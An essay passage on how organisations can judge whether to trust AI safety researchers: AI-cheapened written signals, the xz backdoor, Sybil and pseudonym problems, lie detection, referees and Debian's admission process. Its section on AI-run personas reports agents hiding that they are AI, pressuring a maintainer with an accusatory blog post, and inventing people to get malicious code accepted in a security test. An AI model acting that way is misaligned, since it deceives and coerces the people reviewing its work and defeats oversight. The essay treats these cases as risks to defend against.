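Spence's condition depends on how hard the signal is to produce, and AI has made good writing much easier. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence of the effects, using data from Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire remote workers for small jobs. It covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. Each application included a price and a short written proposal.

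Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they were tailored to the job. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. They measured effort by the time between a worker opening the job advert and applying. They compared applications from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with later ones, mainly from after March 2024. Freelancer.com added its own AI writing tool in April 2023.

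| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5, or 11.9 with the site's AI tool |
| Price cut that helps a worker as much as a typical step up in score | $26 | $15 |
| Increase in the chance of being hired from three extra points | 30–40% | About 10% |
| Does the score predict a completed job with five stars? | Yes | No |
| Does the worker's reputation on the site predict it? | Yes | Yes |

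Before ChatGPT, better proposals usually came from workers who had spent longer on them, and workers who put in more effort did better work. Writing a proposal took only a minute and a half on average. With the site's AI tool, workers who spent longer sent proposals with lower scores. Scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer use the differences to tell who would do the job well.

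Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of losing written signals by removing them entirely from a model of the earlier market. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Because the simulated proposals carried no information, these figures don't measure what happened on the site. The results on completed jobs are also limited to workers who were hired, including only 1,659 in the later period.

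A worker's reputation score depends mostly on past jobs and ratings, and it kept its predictive value after AI arrived. That is encouraging for anyone with a long record, but the score is more like a list of finished projects than like karma, because the people giving the ratings had paid for the work. It also didn't replace the information that proposals had revealed. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the worker characteristics employers could see, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

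Other studies agree that AI helps weaker writers most. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found this for the tool on the same site. Access to the tool also made employers more likely to call applicants back. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters but didn't win them more interviews, because the gains were in standard passages that recruiters care less about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast about a paper of the same name, that AI can make applicants harder to tell apart under some conditions and easier under others.

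The newest work, Vaccari's *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), is a theoretical model of applicants who can send a written application and also take a supervised work trial. AI saves weaker applicants more effort, so a strong applicant may need a far more impressive application to stand out, and producing it can take more effort than AI saves. If standing out isn't worth that effort, strong and weak applicants send the same application and the employer can't tell them apart. A longer trial can prevent this, though some weaker applicants may still pass for strong ones. Vaccari assumes that AI helps less in the trial than in the application, which is more doubtful when the applicant is on a video call and the employer can't see a second screen.

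All of this research is about ability, so it applies to trustworthiness only by analogy, and a two-minute proposal is very different from five years of posts. Still, AI can now draft a thoughtful reply in seconds, so someone willing to fake a record could cut the 1,300 hours in the earlier example to a few hundred.

In 2026 LessWrong began requiring authors to put AI-written text in labelled blocks, on the grounds that such text isn't the author's testimony about what they believe. Its automatic detector now screens established users as well as new ones. EA Forum (2026), a site for people interested in doing good effectively, had relied on authors to disclose AI writing but found that some understated it. Since 3 July, software has sorted posts there into four bands, from no label to almost entirely AI-written. The moderators expect the software to miss some posts with a little AI text. They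 will ban people who use AI replies to build a reputation.

These rules help more with future posts than with old ones. The EA Forum policy doesn't apply to earlier posts, and LessWrong's moderators admit they enforced their previous rule very inconsistently on established users. A reviewer should therefore be most doubtful about who wrote posts from 2023 to early 2026. The Nairobi researcher's posts from their first year predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of unaided ability. Later posts can still show judgement, especially if the researcher can defend them in conversation.

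### What a record does to the odds

The likelihood ratio from the discussion of screening can quantify this argument. Suppose 20 of 10,000 applicants are hostile, so the odds that any one is hostile are 1 to 499. Suppose also that 20% of the honest applicants and 5% of the hostile ones have a long, well-regarded public record. The applicants with such a record are then 1,996 honest people and one hostile person. The likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 5, or 4, and the odds that an applicant with such a record is hostile fall to 1 to 1,996.

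On these invented figures, the record is worth about twice as much as passing the imaginary background check, which had a ratio of 1.9. It also draws on different information, so the organisation would gain from using both.

If AI writing makes a good record easier to fake, the share of hostile applicants who have one might rise from 5% to 15%. Three hostile applicants would then have a record instead of one, and the odds that an applicant with a record is hostile would fall only to about 1 to 665. The posts would look as good as before, but the ratio would drop from 4 to 1.3, and most of the benefit of checking them would be lost.

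AI could also help honest people who have good ideas but struggle to write them up in English. If their share doubled to 40% at the same time, the odds would be about 1 to 1,331. The result depends on whether honest or hostile applicants gain more. The studies of job applications suggest that weak writers gain more, but a hostile applicant isn't necessarily a weak writer.

Lacking a public record should barely count against an applicant. In the original example, 7,984 honest applicants and 19 hostile ones have no record, so the odds that an applicant without one is hostile are 1 to 420, close to the odds before checking for a record. An organisation that required a record would turn away four-fifths of the honest applicants, including many whose previous employers didn't let them publish.

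A reviewer can get a higher ratio by looking for something more specific than a good reputation, such as a hazardous finding that the applicant reported privately and that a developer can confirm. Perhaps 2% of honest applicants and 0.2% of hostile ones could point to such a report. The ratio would then be 10, and the odds that an applicant with this history is hostile would fall to 1 to 4,990. Only about 200 of the 9,980 honest applicants would have such a history, so it is reasonable to give credit for it but not to require it.

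## How an untrustworthy person can acquire a good online reputation

The last example assumed that one in twenty hostile applicants has a long, well-regarded public record. That share is a guess, but at least one attacker has built such a record and used it. Somebody calling themselves Jia Tan helped improve a program for more than two years and put a backdoor in it, a hidden way into other people's computers. A developer discovered the backdoor in March 2024.

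### The xz Utils affair

xz Utils is a free tool for compressing files, and many versions of the Linux operating system include it. The project is open source, so anyone can read the code and propose changes, which a maintainer accepts or refuses. The founder, Lasse Collin, maintained it as an unpaid hobby.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the affair from public emails and code changes. Jia Tan sent a first, harmless change in October 2021, then sent more. In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four changes. In June Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. A second account, Dennis Ens, expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. By the end of that month Collin was calling Jia Tan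 "practically a co-maintainer already".

By December 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and a co-maintainer didn't need anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024). Jia Tan published their first official release in March 2023. In February 2024, 28 months after the first change, they published one that contained the backdoor. On several widely used Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command on a server without logging in. Jia Tan then pressed Fedora and Ubuntu, two of those systems, to adopt the new version.

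Andres Freund, another developer, found the backdoor by accident. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he describes noticing that remote logins on some test systems used too much processing power and that a debugging tool reported errors. He first suspected that someone had tampered with one Linux system's copy of xz, then traced the problem to xz itself. He published a warning on 29 March, five weeks after the release. TechTarget quotes him as saying that the affected versions had mostly reached only pre-release systems.

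Jia Tan did nearly everything in public but hid the most important parts. They disguised some of the malicious code as test data, which reviewers rarely examine, and put another piece only in the packaged release, not in the public code. The accounts that pressed Collin were easier to question. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and *Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that the accounts were probably fake. Anyone could have searched for the addresses in 2022, but plenty of honest people use a new email address for a mailing list, and Collin had no particular reason to check.

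An organisation that assessed Jia Tan in January 2024 would have found two years of working code and the trust of the project's founder, and would have correctly judged them competent. After the discovery, Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, searched the project's history for clues to the attacker's identity and employer, which more than two years of public work had not revealed.

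Open-source projects reacted within days. Debian, another Linux system, went back to an older version of xz and rebuilt the machines that prepare its software. Arch Linux and Haiku began building xz from the public code instead of the packaged release, which makes it harder to hide code from reviewers. According to *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor*, Collin started reversing Jia Tan's changes. GitHub, the website that hosted the project, suspended both Jia Tan's and Collin's accounts and blocked access to the code, so anyone auditing it had to find a copy elsewhere. The projects' changes make tampering easier to catch, but they don't help a tired maintainer judge whether a helpful volunteer is sincere.

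Collin had much less information to judge by than an AI company would. He couldn't ask for a passport, and he badly needed the help. A company that granted access because of good posts alone would be choosing to rely on as little information as he had.

### One person with many accounts

A person's public record includes responses that appear to come from other people, but the same person can write those under other names. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* analyses this general problem in computer networks that guard against a faulty member by giving the same job to several members. This protection fails if one owner poses as many members. Douceur proved that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

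One possible defence is to give every member a hard computing task at the same moment, since an ordinary computer can't do ten at once. But an attacker with ten times the usual computing power can still pass as ten members, and if the tasks arrive at different times, even an ordinary computer can do them one after another. On a forum, the time it took to write as ten different people used to impose a similar limit, but AI has removed most of that work.

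*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check this by hand or in person, and cancel lost or stolen identities. A forum with thousands of members is unlikely to do this.

An organisation assessing one applicant has an easier job, because it can check that the five people who argued most with the Nairobi researcher are real and separate people. Detailed criticism from three known researchers is better evidence than praise from thirty accounts nobody can identify. LessWrong's weighted voting also helps a little, because a batch of new accounts has limited power over a post's score.

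### Names that people can drop, sell or lose

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when anyone can abandon a bad name and start again. In its model, people meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other person loses 1.

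Players who can't change names are better off not cheating, because others can punish known cheats and cooperate with everyone else. If new names are free, though, a cheat can take the extra point and return as an apparently innocent newcomer. Established players can prevent this by cheating every newcomer at first, which Friedman and Resnick call making newcomers "pay their dues". A cheat who returns under a new name and meets an established player then loses 1 point instead of gaining 1. That 2-point loss outweighs the 1 point gained by cheating, so anyone who expects to stay does better by behaving well and keeping their name. This also hurts honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better once a few players are malicious or make mistakes.

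The Nairobi researcher has spent five years posting under one pseudonym, which is a reason not to abandon it. However, the organisation sees only the name the researcher chose to present. Someone who leaked a draft under another pseudonym, then started again under a new one five years ago, would have the same clean record.

Ford and Strauss argue that the problem is disposable names, not anonymity. They propose "pseudonym parties", in-person gatherings where each guest gets one lasting online persona. Friedman and Resnick propose that a trusted issuer use encryption to give each person a single pseudonym per community without revealing who they are. They also consider entry fees, which let members trust newcomers but exclude people who can't afford to pay.

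An untrustworthy person can also buy an account that already has a good reputation. A Press Herald opinion column once put the price of a verified social media account from 2009 at about $900. That price is old and is a poor guide to research forums, where a buyer would also have to keep up the quality of the writing.

An untrustworthy person can also steal an account with a good reputation instead of buying one. In May 2026, Williamson (2026), who works on quality assurance at Fedora, warned colleagues that an AI system had been acting through an established contributor's account. According to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*, the system had closed bug reports, posted invented fixes and got bad code into Anaconda, Fedora's installer. The contributor replied that someone had stolen the login details. Fedora volunteers then had to review everything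 the account had done, because they could no longer tell from its history who had done the work.

Attackers can alter old entries in a developer's record. ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026) describes a campaign, linked to North Korea, that has reached at least 7,609 repositories belonging to 2,330 accounts. Malware on a developer's computer rewrites the developer's past changes but keeps the original author and date. The attackers do this to spread the malware, not to fake careers. Still, code dated 2023 may have changed last month, so a copy that somebody else saved at the time is better evidence. Earlier waves of the campaign used fake job sites with take-home tests, so honest people looking for remote work are among the likely victims.

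### AI-run personas

In early 2026 an account named Kai Gritun proposed more than 100 code changes in two weeks, and major projects accepted some of them. Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that the account belonged to an AI agent and didn't disclose this when it proposed the changes. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), however, the agent told the maintainer Nolan Lawson in an email that it was an AI and cited its accepted code as a credential.

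Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, warned that such accounts could prepare the way for attacks like the one on xz. Socket has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells protection against these attacks. Kai Gritun's changes may all have been useful, but Jia Tan's early changes were useful too, and Jia Tan waited more than three months for Collin to accept the first.

Agents have also pressured the people who review their work. Willison (2026) describes one that responded to a refusal by publishing a blog post accusing the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, of prejudice. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case much closer to the xz affair. An agent taking a security test invented several people to persuade a real maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had given the agent open internet access and switched off some of its safeguards,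 so the case doesn't show how often released models would do this. But the agent had no instruction to deceive anyone, and the episode took at most four days.

All these agents worked on code. No published case seems to involve an AI-run persona that stayed respected on an AI safety forum for years, though a successful one might not have been discovered.

LessWrong lets an AI agent post only if it works with a human who puts substantial thought into the text and vouches for it, and the post's main author must be an existing human account. It makes an exception for an agent that has little-known information and good reason to think publishing it would substantially improve humanity's future. Moderators can enforce the general rule only if they recognise that an agent is posting, and their software examines the writing, not who controls the account.

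The software also can't show how much of a post its author wrote. When LessWrong announced its 2026 rules, an established researcher listed four popular posts written with substantial AI help. The detector had scored all four at zero, so an employer can't treat a zero score as proof of unaided work. Moderators were content to leave the posts unlabelled because the researcher had dictated the first drafts and edited the results. One moderator added that many users with high karma misjudge whether AI-edited text still expresses what they think.

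EA Forum moderators call their detector "remarkably accurate", but they don't give an error rate. An author who disputes a label can ask the moderators to review it.

### When a sincere author changes

A careful reviewer may find signs of fabrication in an invented record, such as critics who don't exist. There are none to find if the author was sincere and changed later. Suppose the Nairobi researcher meant every word for five years, and in the sixth year somebody threatens their brother. The existing posts are still honest, so rereading them won't reveal the threat. A disillusioned author might let some bitterness into new posts, but one who has taken money or been threatened has good reason to keep writing as usual.

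In the previous section's example, 1,996 honest applicants and one hostile applicant had good records. If one in 1,000 of the honest applicants became hostile each year, which is another invented figure, about six would have done so after three years, compared with the one original infiltrator. Reading their old posts, however carefully, would not identify them.

New posts may not help much either. Once researchers start confidential work, they can't write about most of what they do, so they tend to publish less just when the organisation has a reason to watch their public writing. Six months of silence could mean a new baby, a demanding project or serious trouble.

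It isn't certain whether Jia Tan planned the attack from the start. The fake supporters in 2022 make that much more likely, but a sincere volunteer could have been selling their help or their account by 2024. Requiring a second person to approve each release would have been useful in either case.

### Honest researchers with thin records

Many trustworthy people have a public record that looks worse than Jia Tan's did.

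| Honest researcher | Why the record looks weak | What an organisation could examine instead |
|---|---|---|
| **Writes little** | A full-time job, children, or a dislike of public argument | A paid work test |
| **Works in another language** | Reviewers can't read the best work | The original papers, with a translator's help |
| **Holds unpopular views** | Readers ignore the posts or vote them down | The arguments, without the scores |
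| **Has worked under secrecy** | The employer didn't allow publication | The employer's confirmation of dates, role and conduct |

The last error is the most perverse because it penalises discretion. A researcher who spent eight years at a government laboratory without leaking anything has shown more discretion than most forum authors ever have the chance to show, but comes last if an organisation ranks applicants by their posts.

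Rules against AI writing may also be harder on people who struggle with English or with ordinary prose. The EA Forum recommends that non-native speakers ask an AI to point out grammatical mistakes, then make the corrections themselves. It also lets authors have an AI redraft a whole post, but the post may then carry an AI label that puts some readers off. One user told LessWrong's moderators that Claude translates their thoughts into "normal speak". In one discussion, the comment they wrote with Claude's help got 13 upvotes and the one they wrote alone got 1. Two comments are weak evidence, but an employer who saw only the comment written without Claude might have missed a good researcher.

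Suspicion of AI accounts also makes it harder for honest beginners to earn a reputation. In *A letter to the Editor*, a complaint to LessWrong, a newcomer named Richard asks for "quality control, not a purity test". Another user replied that the site mainly wants to keep out low-effort posts. Geerling, who manages more than 300 projects and has seen poor AI submissions increase, writes in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that GitHub now lets maintainers refuse outside proposals altogether. Refusing them saves maintainers a lot of wasted work, but a beginner in Nairobi loses one of the few places where a stranger could have earned a reputation.

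### In defence of the public record

The xz affair seems less damning when compared with government vetting. The xz backdoor lasted five weeks, while the Cuban agents Ana Montes and Kendall Myers went undetected in cleared jobs for far longer. This comparison favors open source because it leaves out undiscovered attacks. But clearance investigations can also fail for decades, so an occasional fraud isn't enough reason to ignore public work.

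Far more people also scrutinise public work than a confidential file. Nobody had assigned Freund to check xz. In the AISI case, a member of the public suspected the agent's code and opened it in an isolated environment. Public scrutiny works best on code, because running it can expose a hidden flaw. Forum readers can test whether an argument is sound, which makes competence harder to fake, but they can't test whether its author would keep a secret.

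There is also a case for trusting people who write under pseudonyms. Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, argue that people want others to think well of them even when nobody knows who they are. They accept that a bad reputation does less harm to someone using a pseudonym, who can change it or use different names with different audiences. Someone who has kept one pseudonym for five years has given up much of that protection, unless they have others.

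A long deception takes a lot of work and may still fail. Jia Tan spent 28 months doing real work for one attempt, and could no longer use the name once Freund published the warning. Outsiders reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day it was announced, with a contractor's help. Most attackers would prefer that kind of quick access while it is available. If companies prevent it, and AI agents can keep up a convincing persona with almost no effort, long deception will become more attractive than it was in 2021.

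## References, vouching and meeting in person

If an organisation doubts what it can learn from the Nairobi researcher's posts, it can interview the researcher, phone people who know them or fly them in for a week. Many managers would feel surer of someone after a week together than after reading five years of their writing. People usually judge a public record against that feeling, so it matters how reliable the feeling is.

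### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements, and a typical statement lasted just under a minute. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The judges were right about 54% of the time. They tended to believe what they heard, so they recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

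The judges therefore believed 61% of true statements and 53% of false ones, so a judge's belief has a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. In the earlier example with two hostile applicants in 1,000, that would raise the odds that an applicant is trustworthy from 499:1 to about 574:1, whereas passing the imaginary background check raised them to about 948:1. The comparison is crude because an interviewer hears much more than one short statement, but an applicant with something to hide has also had longer to prepare.

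Bond and DePaulo also looked at conditions that might make people better at this.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Seeing the speaker without sound | 50.5% correct |
| Hearing the speaker without a picture | 53.0% correct |
| Seeing and hearing the speaker | 54.0% correct |
| Reading a transcript | No significant difference from hearing the speaker |
| Having seen or heard the speaker before | 55.9% correct, against 52.3% without |
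| Talking with the speaker instead of watching | No significant difference in controlled comparisons |
| Being a professional, such as a police officer or job interviewer | No better than other people judging the same statements |

In the transcript result, seeing a person's face added almost nothing to their words. This weakens the case for needing to see candidates in order to judge them.

Judging applicants' honesty by how they come across can mislead. People with a strong reason to want to be believed looked less honest on video whether or not they were lying, and an applicant who badly needs the job has such a reason. A later analysis, *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), found that people strongly associate seeming incompetent with lying. A nervous researcher answering in a third language could easily seem incompetent while telling the truth.

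These experiments leave out most of what an employer could use, because the judges had to decide on the spot and couldn't check anything. Outside the laboratory, according to Bond and DePaulo, people usually discover a lie days, weeks or months later, through physical evidence or from somebody else. The even mix of lies and truths is also artificial, a problem that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines using the same data. In the example with two hostile applicants in 1,000, an interviewer who believed everybody would be right 99.8% of the time but would miss both hostile applicants.

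An interview is therefore more useful for collecting claims to check than for judging someone's manner. If the researcher describes a dispute with a former supervisor over whether to publish a result, the organisation can ask the supervisor about it. Interviews are better at predicting how well someone will do the job, especially when interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers the same way. There seems to be no comparable research on whether interviews or reference checks predict leaks.

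### Meeting first and working apart later

A meeting might also change how people behave afterwards. Rocco (1996) tested this in *Cooperative Efforts in Electronic Contexts* with twelve groups of six strangers, who played a game for money. In each of 28 rounds, players chose how much to contribute to a common fund. Everyone did well if everyone contributed, but each player could earn more by contributing less. Each group stopped three times to discuss what to do.

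Three groups held these discussions face to face, and cooperation became stable. Six groups used only email. They reached agreements, but one or two members soon broke them, others followed, and cooperation collapsed. The last three groups also used email but had done a team exercise in person the day before, and they cooperated almost as well as the face-to-face groups. Rocco's better-known 1998 paper, *Trust Breaks Down in Electronic Contexts*, reported the same benefit from an initial meeting.

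That experiment had only twelve groups, and few remote teams now rely on email alone. Bos, Olson and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development*, tested video, phone calls, text chat and face-to-face discussion with 66 groups of three. Each player had 30 tokens a round. If all three kept their tokens, each earned 60. If all three put them into the group fund, each earned 90, but a lone holdout would get 120 and leave the others with 60.

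Over the whole game, the video and phone groups did nearly as well as those that met in person, and the text chat groups did clearly worse. But the video and phone groups took longer to start cooperating fully, and their agreements broke down more easily between discussions. Cheap conference phones did about as well as an elaborate video system designed to give near eye contact.

Later research suggests that trust also depends on what people talk about. In *Communication, Expectations and Trust*, Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk (2020) compared face-to-face talk, Facebook groups and anonymous chat among players of a game that involved trusting a partner with money. They found that social and emotional conversation affected players' willingness to trust, as did discussion of the game. A remote team that discusses only tasks may be missing some of the conversation that affects trust.

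Distance may also matter less once people have worked together for a while. Henry (2000), in *Perceptions of Cooperation in a Longitudinal Social Dilemma*, studied groups that wrote an essay together every week and found no difference in perceived cooperation between those that met in person and those that used computers. Writing weekly essays together is closer to a research collaboration than playing a game for an hour or two, but people's impressions of cooperation may not match how much everyone contributed.

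Meeting in person will probably make a researcher feel some obligation to their colleagues, so they might be less tempted to cut corners and quicker to admit a mistake. But none of these experiments included a player who had joined to steal something, and an infiltrator would gain the extra trust too. Bond and DePaulo found that people rated someone they were talking with as more truthful than onlookers did, but were not significantly better than the onlookers at telling lies from truths. A week together could therefore make a manager much more confident in a researcher without making the manager's judgement much more accurate.

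### How vouching works

A referee who has worked with a researcher for two years has had time to see behavior an interviewer can't. The referee may know that the researcher kept an unpublished result confidential, or reported a lost laptop within the hour. When referees vouch for a researcher, they share this knowledge and risk their own reputation.

A referee's good reputation matters only if they have more to lose from a bad recommendation than to gain from making it. A mentor gains when former fellows get good jobs, and may lose almost nothing if one of them leaks a file three years later. The organisation can give referees more to lose by recording who recommended whom and taking that record into account the next time they vouch for someone. If referees have too much to lose, though, sensible people will refuse to recommend anyone they don't know extremely well.

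Candidates usually choose their own referees, so we should expect some praise. Suppose a referee would recommend 90% of trustworthy candidates and 30% of untrustworthy ones. One recommendation then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and three independent recommendations have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. If the second and third referees are repeating the first one's opinion, the combined ratio is still 3. If there is an even chance that they are repeating it, the ratio is only about 5, so even a moderate suspicion of copying removes most of the benefit of the extra references.

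AI safety is a small field, so it is hard to find referees whose opinions are independent. Three people might praise the Nairobi researcher because all three read the same forum and admired the same posts. The organisation would then be counting those posts three times. It can ask each referee what they saw themselves and what they heard from others. It can also look for someone the candidate didn't name, such as a colleague who left the same project early.

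### The people who trusted Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and started the exchange FTX in 2019. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can. Many of them fund or work on AI safety. FTX collapsed in November 2022, with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

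Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable Future Fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in under nine months, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. The philosopher Nick Beckstead ran the fund, and another philosopher, Will MacAskill, advised it without pay, including on how much to spend on areas such as AI.

Some of Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had distrusted him for years. In April 2018, four Alameda executives confronted him and asked him to resign. Their planning document included the line "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, and they left along with about half of the 30 staff. TIME's sources say that Tara Mac Aulay, his co-founder, and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, who was then at the funder Open Philanthropy. In 2022, when MacAskill offered to introduce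 Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, Musk texted, "You vouch for him?" MacAskill answered, "Very much so!"

In *Personal reflections on FTX* (April 2024), MacAskill explained why the earlier dispute hadn't worried him more. The investor most involved in it had kept some money in Alameda. Leading investment firms, including Sequoia, had backed FTX. Several former critics had started trading on FTX, advising the fund or accepting its grants, and he couldn't remember any of them raising concerns with him in 2022. He also recalls the original complaints as being about recklessness and bad management, but TIME's sources say they told him about dishonesty too.

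Those three seemingly separate endorsements had a common cause, which was FTX's apparent success. One former employee wrote that they had expected Alameda to blow up, and had "conceded epistemic defeat" when it didn't. A forum commenter put the risk of FTX losing customers' money at 10% a year in November 2021, then halved that estimate by March 2022, citing Sequoia's investment as one reason. The critics and the commenter were all reacting to FTX's success, and so was MacAskill when he relied on them. That success was weak evidence of honesty, and it was partly fake.

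Sequoia also judged FTX as an investment. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), MacAskill said he now trusts venture capitalists less, because an investor loses the same money whether a company is fraudulent or merely fails. An organisation should likewise ask what a well-known employer or fellowship on a CV selected for, since a programme that chose someone for their mathematics hasn't vouched for their discretion.

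Money may also have distorted the signals. A reply to MacAskill's post goes too far in calling the critics' return "completely meaningless" as evidence on the grounds that staying close to FTX meant staying close to its funding. Some of the critics kept much of their own savings on the exchange, which they would hardly have done if they suspected theft. But the funding helps explain why few people had much reason to keep asking questions. An early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement discouraged people who hoped to work in it from speaking out.

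MacAskill and the other leaders have a reasonable defence. None of the people who warned them told TIME that they had predicted the fraud, and nobody has accused the leaders of a crime. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, a former Alameda employee points out that people who left before FTX existed couldn't have had first-hand knowledge of what it did later. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* raises the possibility that MacAskill and his colleagues lacked the expertise to weigh the warnings. Still, someone who can't assess a warning can pass it on when asked for a reference. Musk would have learned more from hearing that some people who worked with Bankman-Fried had left and that he should talk to them.

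The warnings were also scattered. The commenter who estimated FTX's risk told one person about several concerns, and later found that that person had forgotten most of them. Others asked whether it was anybody's job to collect such information. An organisation that vets researchers can give one person that job, and can ask the same referees again after a year.

MacAskill's main lesson was to rely less on judging character and more on oversight and incentives. He also now assumes that effective altruists have ordinary levels of integrity unless there is good evidence otherwise. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, thought character deserved more weight, and suggested that certain traits could make someone five or ten times more likely to commit a major fraud. MacAskill agreed this was probably true but doubted that anyone could measure the traits well enough. The research on lie detection supports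 his doubt, at least when measuring them means meeting someone and forming an impression.

### How Debian admits developers

Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux, has a formal process, set out in its *Applicant's Checklist*, for giving power to people who may live on another continent. According to Debian's *New Members Corner*, a full developer can upload any software package, log in to most of the project's machines, vote, and read a private mailing list. A malicious developer could put harmful code on a huge number of computers.

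| Step | What happens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Work record** | The applicant contributes first, usually maintaining packages for six months | Competence and persistence |
| **Advocate** | A developer who has worked with the applicant recommends them in a signed email | Private knowledge and a name at stake |
| **Identity** | At least two developers sign the applicant's cryptographic key | A link between the key and a person |
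| **Philosophy and procedures** | The applicant explains their view of free software and applies Debian's rules to concrete situations | Stated loyalty and knowledge of the rules |
| **Tasks and skills** | The applicant submits work and answers questions about it | More evidence of competence |
| **Review** | Other members check a written report and decide | A judgement by someone other than the advocate |

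The *work record* is public, so an assessor can inspect it without relying on anyone's opinion. It is also the easiest step for a patient attacker to pass. Jia Tan did two years of useful work on xz before adding a backdoor.

Debian's *Applying to Become a Member* requires the *advocate* to have worked with the applicant over the past months, so being a friend who likes the applicant's posts is not enough. Debian's *Advocating a prospective member* tells advocates to consider whether they want to see the applicant in the project. That question is vague, and an advocate for someone who will handle secrets should have to answer a narrower one, such as what confidential information the person has held and what they did with it.

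*Key signing* establishes identity through a chain of acquaintances instead of a central office. The applicant uses a cryptographic key to sign messages and, later, software. A developer who signs that key publicly states that it belongs to the named person, normally after meeting them and checking an identity document. Signatures from two developers who met the applicant at different times are stronger evidence than signatures from two who looked at the same passport at the same event. Developers are unlikely to be experts on forged passports, so key signing is weaker than a formal identity check, but it forces an applicant using an invented name to appear somewhere or send a stand-in.

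The *philosophy* test is probably the least useful against a liar, because anybody can learn the answers Debian wants. Asking applicants to apply the *procedures* is better. An AI company could similarly ask researchers what they would do if a journalist asked whether they had access to an unreleased model. A good answer wouldn't prove that they would act that way, but a bad one would show that they need training.

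Debian divides the review among people with different roles. An Application Manager collects the evidence, and Debian's *Checklist for Application Managers* requires the final report to include logs of all discussion with the applicant. A separate team checks the report. The Debian Account Managers, who can also expel members, then decide. A persuasive advocate therefore can't admit an applicant alone, and the people who decide can read what the applicant wrote instead of relying on a summary. If reviewers had only the advocate's opinion, adding more of them would mostly repeat it.

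### How Debian's process has fared

Debian has used versions of this process for more than two decades, but there seems to be no published study of how many bad applicants it stops or how many good ones it loses. Debian calls the process "very strict and thorough" and accepts that it takes a long time. Welton complained on a Debian mailing list in 2001 that the organisation was turning into a bureaucracy. Six months of unpaid work before applying is also a lot to ask of someone who has to earn a living.

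Careful admission hasn't prevented serious mistakes. In 2006 a Debian developer removed some code from OpenSSL, a security tool, and accidentally made the keys it created easy to guess. Nobody reported the flaw publicly until 2008, although anyone could have read the change. The developer was honest and skilled, so a stricter test of either quality probably wouldn't have helped, but a second person reviewing the change might have caught the mistake.

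### Whether the same steps could protect secrets

Debian's process relies on being able to discover and limit problems after it admits a developer. Developers sign the packages they upload, so the project can trace a bad one to a key. Outsiders can read the code, and Debian can withdraw a bad package and publish a fix, as it did with OpenSSL, though computers may be harmed in the meantime.

None of this would help with the unredacted biological results, which the organisation can't take back once the Nairobi researcher has read them. The public also can't help detect a leak, because only insiders know what the secret was. Debian's process is a poor model for protecting material that could help someone make a weapon, because the closest thing it has to a secret is a private mailing list that every full developer can read.

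Debian describes registration as "verifying your identity and intentions, and checking your technical skills". The steps verify identity reasonably well and check skills well. To judge intentions, Debian has the advocate's opinion, the applicant's statements and a record of their public behaviour. An AI safety organisation would have roughly the same evidence.

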